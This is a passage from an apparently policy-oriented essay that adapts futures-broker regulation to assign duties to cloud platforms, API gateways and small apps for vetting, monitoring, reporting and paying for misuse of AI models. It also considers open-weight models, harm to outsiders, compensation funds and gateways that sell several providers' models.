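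| Duty | Cloud platform | Gateway | Two-person app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who may pass on access | Refuses gateways that lack approval | Gets approval, and refuses unapproved resellers | Finds a guarantor or shows it has enough capital |
| Vetting customers | Identifies the gateway | Identifies the app's owners | Makes users log in, and relies on a larger firm for any ID check |
| Monitoring use | Scans requests and compares accounts | Compares apps and passes on safety identifiers | Limits each user's requests and looks into warnings |
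| Reporting misuse | Tells the gateway and Anthropic | Tells the app, and reports serious cases upwards | Replies with what it found |
| Cutting off access | Blocks one identifier, or the gateway if necessary | Blocks one user, or the app if it does not act | Closes the user's account |
| Paying for harm | Pays for its own failures | Pays for its own failures and those of apps it guarantees | Pays first, up to what it has |

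The first duty needs the largest change from futures law, because there are too many small apps to register them all, as futures law does with introducing brokers. The gateway would have to pay for a bad app, so it could screen apps instead and publish a list of those it guarantees. Only apps using the most dangerous models would also need a regulator's approval.

AWS would not have to vet the gateway's customers if the gateway had its own legal duty to identify them. Without such a duty, AWS should have to ask for verified user profiles or refuse the gateway's business.

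The futures model is most helpful for monitoring, because under it the smallest firm doesn't have to do the hardest work. A two-person firm can't build a malware classifier or read every conversation, but it can cap each student at perhaps 200 requests a day, send a safety identifier with each request, and answer emails about suspicious users. AWS would scan the text, as it already can for Claude Fable, and the gateway would look for the same behaviour across several apps.

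No agency yet collects reports of AI misuse as FinCEN does for suspicious financial activity, so a warning should at least reach the firm that can identify the user. AWS would give the gateway the request number and safety identifier, and the gateway would pass them to the app, which would look up the student.

The app should normally have the first chance to cut off access. A rule might give it 24 hours, or no time at all if the request concerned a biological weapon. If the app ignored several warnings, the gateway would cut it off. AWS would suspend the gateway only if the gateway also failed to act.

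Paying for harm is the hardest duty to copy. An independent introducing broker needs $45,000 in capital. That would be a heavy burden for a two-person team and would still cover very little of a large theft. A guarantee might cost less than it appears. If a gateway guaranteed 1,000 apps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $200,000 claim, it would expect to pay $200 a year per app. For an app that spends $300 a month on the model, this would add less than 6 percent to the bill.

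These figures are illustrative, and nobody has good data on the real ones. If the possible claim were $20 million instead, the guarantee would cost $20,000 per app each year, and almost every small app would close. Capping the guarantee, perhaps at $1 million, would keep the cost manageable, but someone else would have to bear losses above the cap.

### Models that anyone can download

A farmer needs an exchange and a broker to trade wheat futures, but anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public, and run it without asking its developer. Kraakman's work on gatekeepers suggests that this is a serious problem, because gatekeeping works poorly against deliberate wrongdoers if they can easily go around an honest gatekeeper. For example, a student whose request Claude refuses may be able to get the same program from an open-weight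 model.

Williams and colleagues consider many upstream duties impractical for open models. Once someone has a copy, the developer can't monitor its use or revoke access. But someone who modifies the copy may be better able to test it for new risks than a firm that has only API access to a model.

A check can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. In the earlier example, the app's check prevents an expected harm of 50 and costs 10. If half the people it stops do the same harm with an open-weight model, it still prevents 25. It remains worthwhile until more than 80 percent of them switch successfully. The provider's check, if it is the only one, costs three times as much, so it stops being worthwhile once more than 40 percent switch. Expensive checks therefore stop being worthwhile at a much lower rate of switching to open-weight models than cheap ones do.

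The known cases suggest that many wrongdoers still prefer commercial models. Xanthorox's operators depended on them, and the members of Storm-2139 stole keys to use them. This evidence is biased, though, because people who run open-weight models on their own computers don't appear in commercial providers' reports.

Many people also don't have the hardware to run a large model, so they rent it or pay a company to run the model for them. A cloud platform that runs an open-weight model for its customers can examine their requests much as it does for Claude. The law could therefore give monitoring duties to any company that runs a model for other people, whether or not it developed the model. A criminal with their own computers would still escape monitoring, but fewer people could do that than could open an account with a careless gateway.

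Duties also need to fall as open-weight models improve, so that the strictest ones apply only to abilities that people can't yet get elsewhere.

### Harm to outsiders

A futures guarantee protects customers, who can choose a safer broker, but the person whose passwords the student stole did not choose the homework app and may not know that the thief used AI.

The economic case for liability is in one way stronger when misuse harms outsiders. Kraakman explains that it may not matter which firm is liable if both can pay and can easily bargain with each other, because they can agree to shift the cost. An outsider can't take part in that bargain. Customers may put pressure on an app that loses their data, but they have little reason to leave one that helps somebody steal from strangers, so the law has to provide most of the incentive to prevent that harm.

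A regulator can also enforce vetting and monitoring duties without waiting for a victim to come forward, as the Interactive Brokers case showed for money laundering.

Compensation needs a different system. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes pooled compensation schemes alongside ordinary lawsuits and cites the American fund for vaccine injuries. About 60 percent of that fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. An AI fund could similarly pay someone whose bank account was emptied by malware, without first determining how much each company in the chain contributed to the harm.

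Shavell cites a New Jersey fund, supported by car insurers, for people hurt by drivers who couldn't pay. Model providers could pay into a similar AI fund according to their sales, to cover losses above the limit of a gateway's guarantee.

But a fund that careful and careless firms pay into equally gives neither a reason to improve, so contributions would have to rise for firms that ignored warnings or failed audits. The fund would also need proof that a model was involved, or it would end up paying for all computer crime. Logs and safety identifiers could sometimes supply that proof, but a victim would often find only the malware, with no sign of who or what wrote it.

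### Gateways that sell several providers' models

An introducing broker has at most one guarantor, but a gateway may sell models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time. None of the three providers sees all of the gateway's traffic, so none would want to guarantee everything the gateway does. If OpenAI alone became the guarantor, it would also gain power over a firm that sells its rivals' models, which would worsen the competition problem.

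Each provider could guarantee only the requests that reached its own model. That would work for the student, because the gateway's records would show which model wrote the password stealer. It would work less well for someone who asked Claude to find a weakness, GPT-6 Astra to write the code and Gemini to draft the phishing email, because each answer might look harmless to the company that supplied it.

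For losses like these, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American pollution cleanup law. Each company that contributed would be liable for a share unless it could show otherwise. All three providers would then have a reason to pool warning signals and to keep good records, without which a company would find it hard to reduce its share.

A large gateway could operate like a futures commission merchant rather than an introducing broker. A futures commission merchant can trade on several exchanges without any of them guaranteeing it, because it holds its own capital and answers for its own customers. The gateway would need enough capital or insurance to cover the apps it guarantees, and an insurer would have a reason to inspect its monitoring. The providers would still have their own duties, but none would have to guarantee the gateway's whole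 business.

A gateway with three employees might be unable to raise the capital or find an insurer. It could then act more like an introducing broker by buying all its models through one larger gateway or cloud platform, which would guarantee it and see all its traffic. Its customers could then choose only among the models the larger firm carried, and the small gateway would have less freedom to look for better prices.
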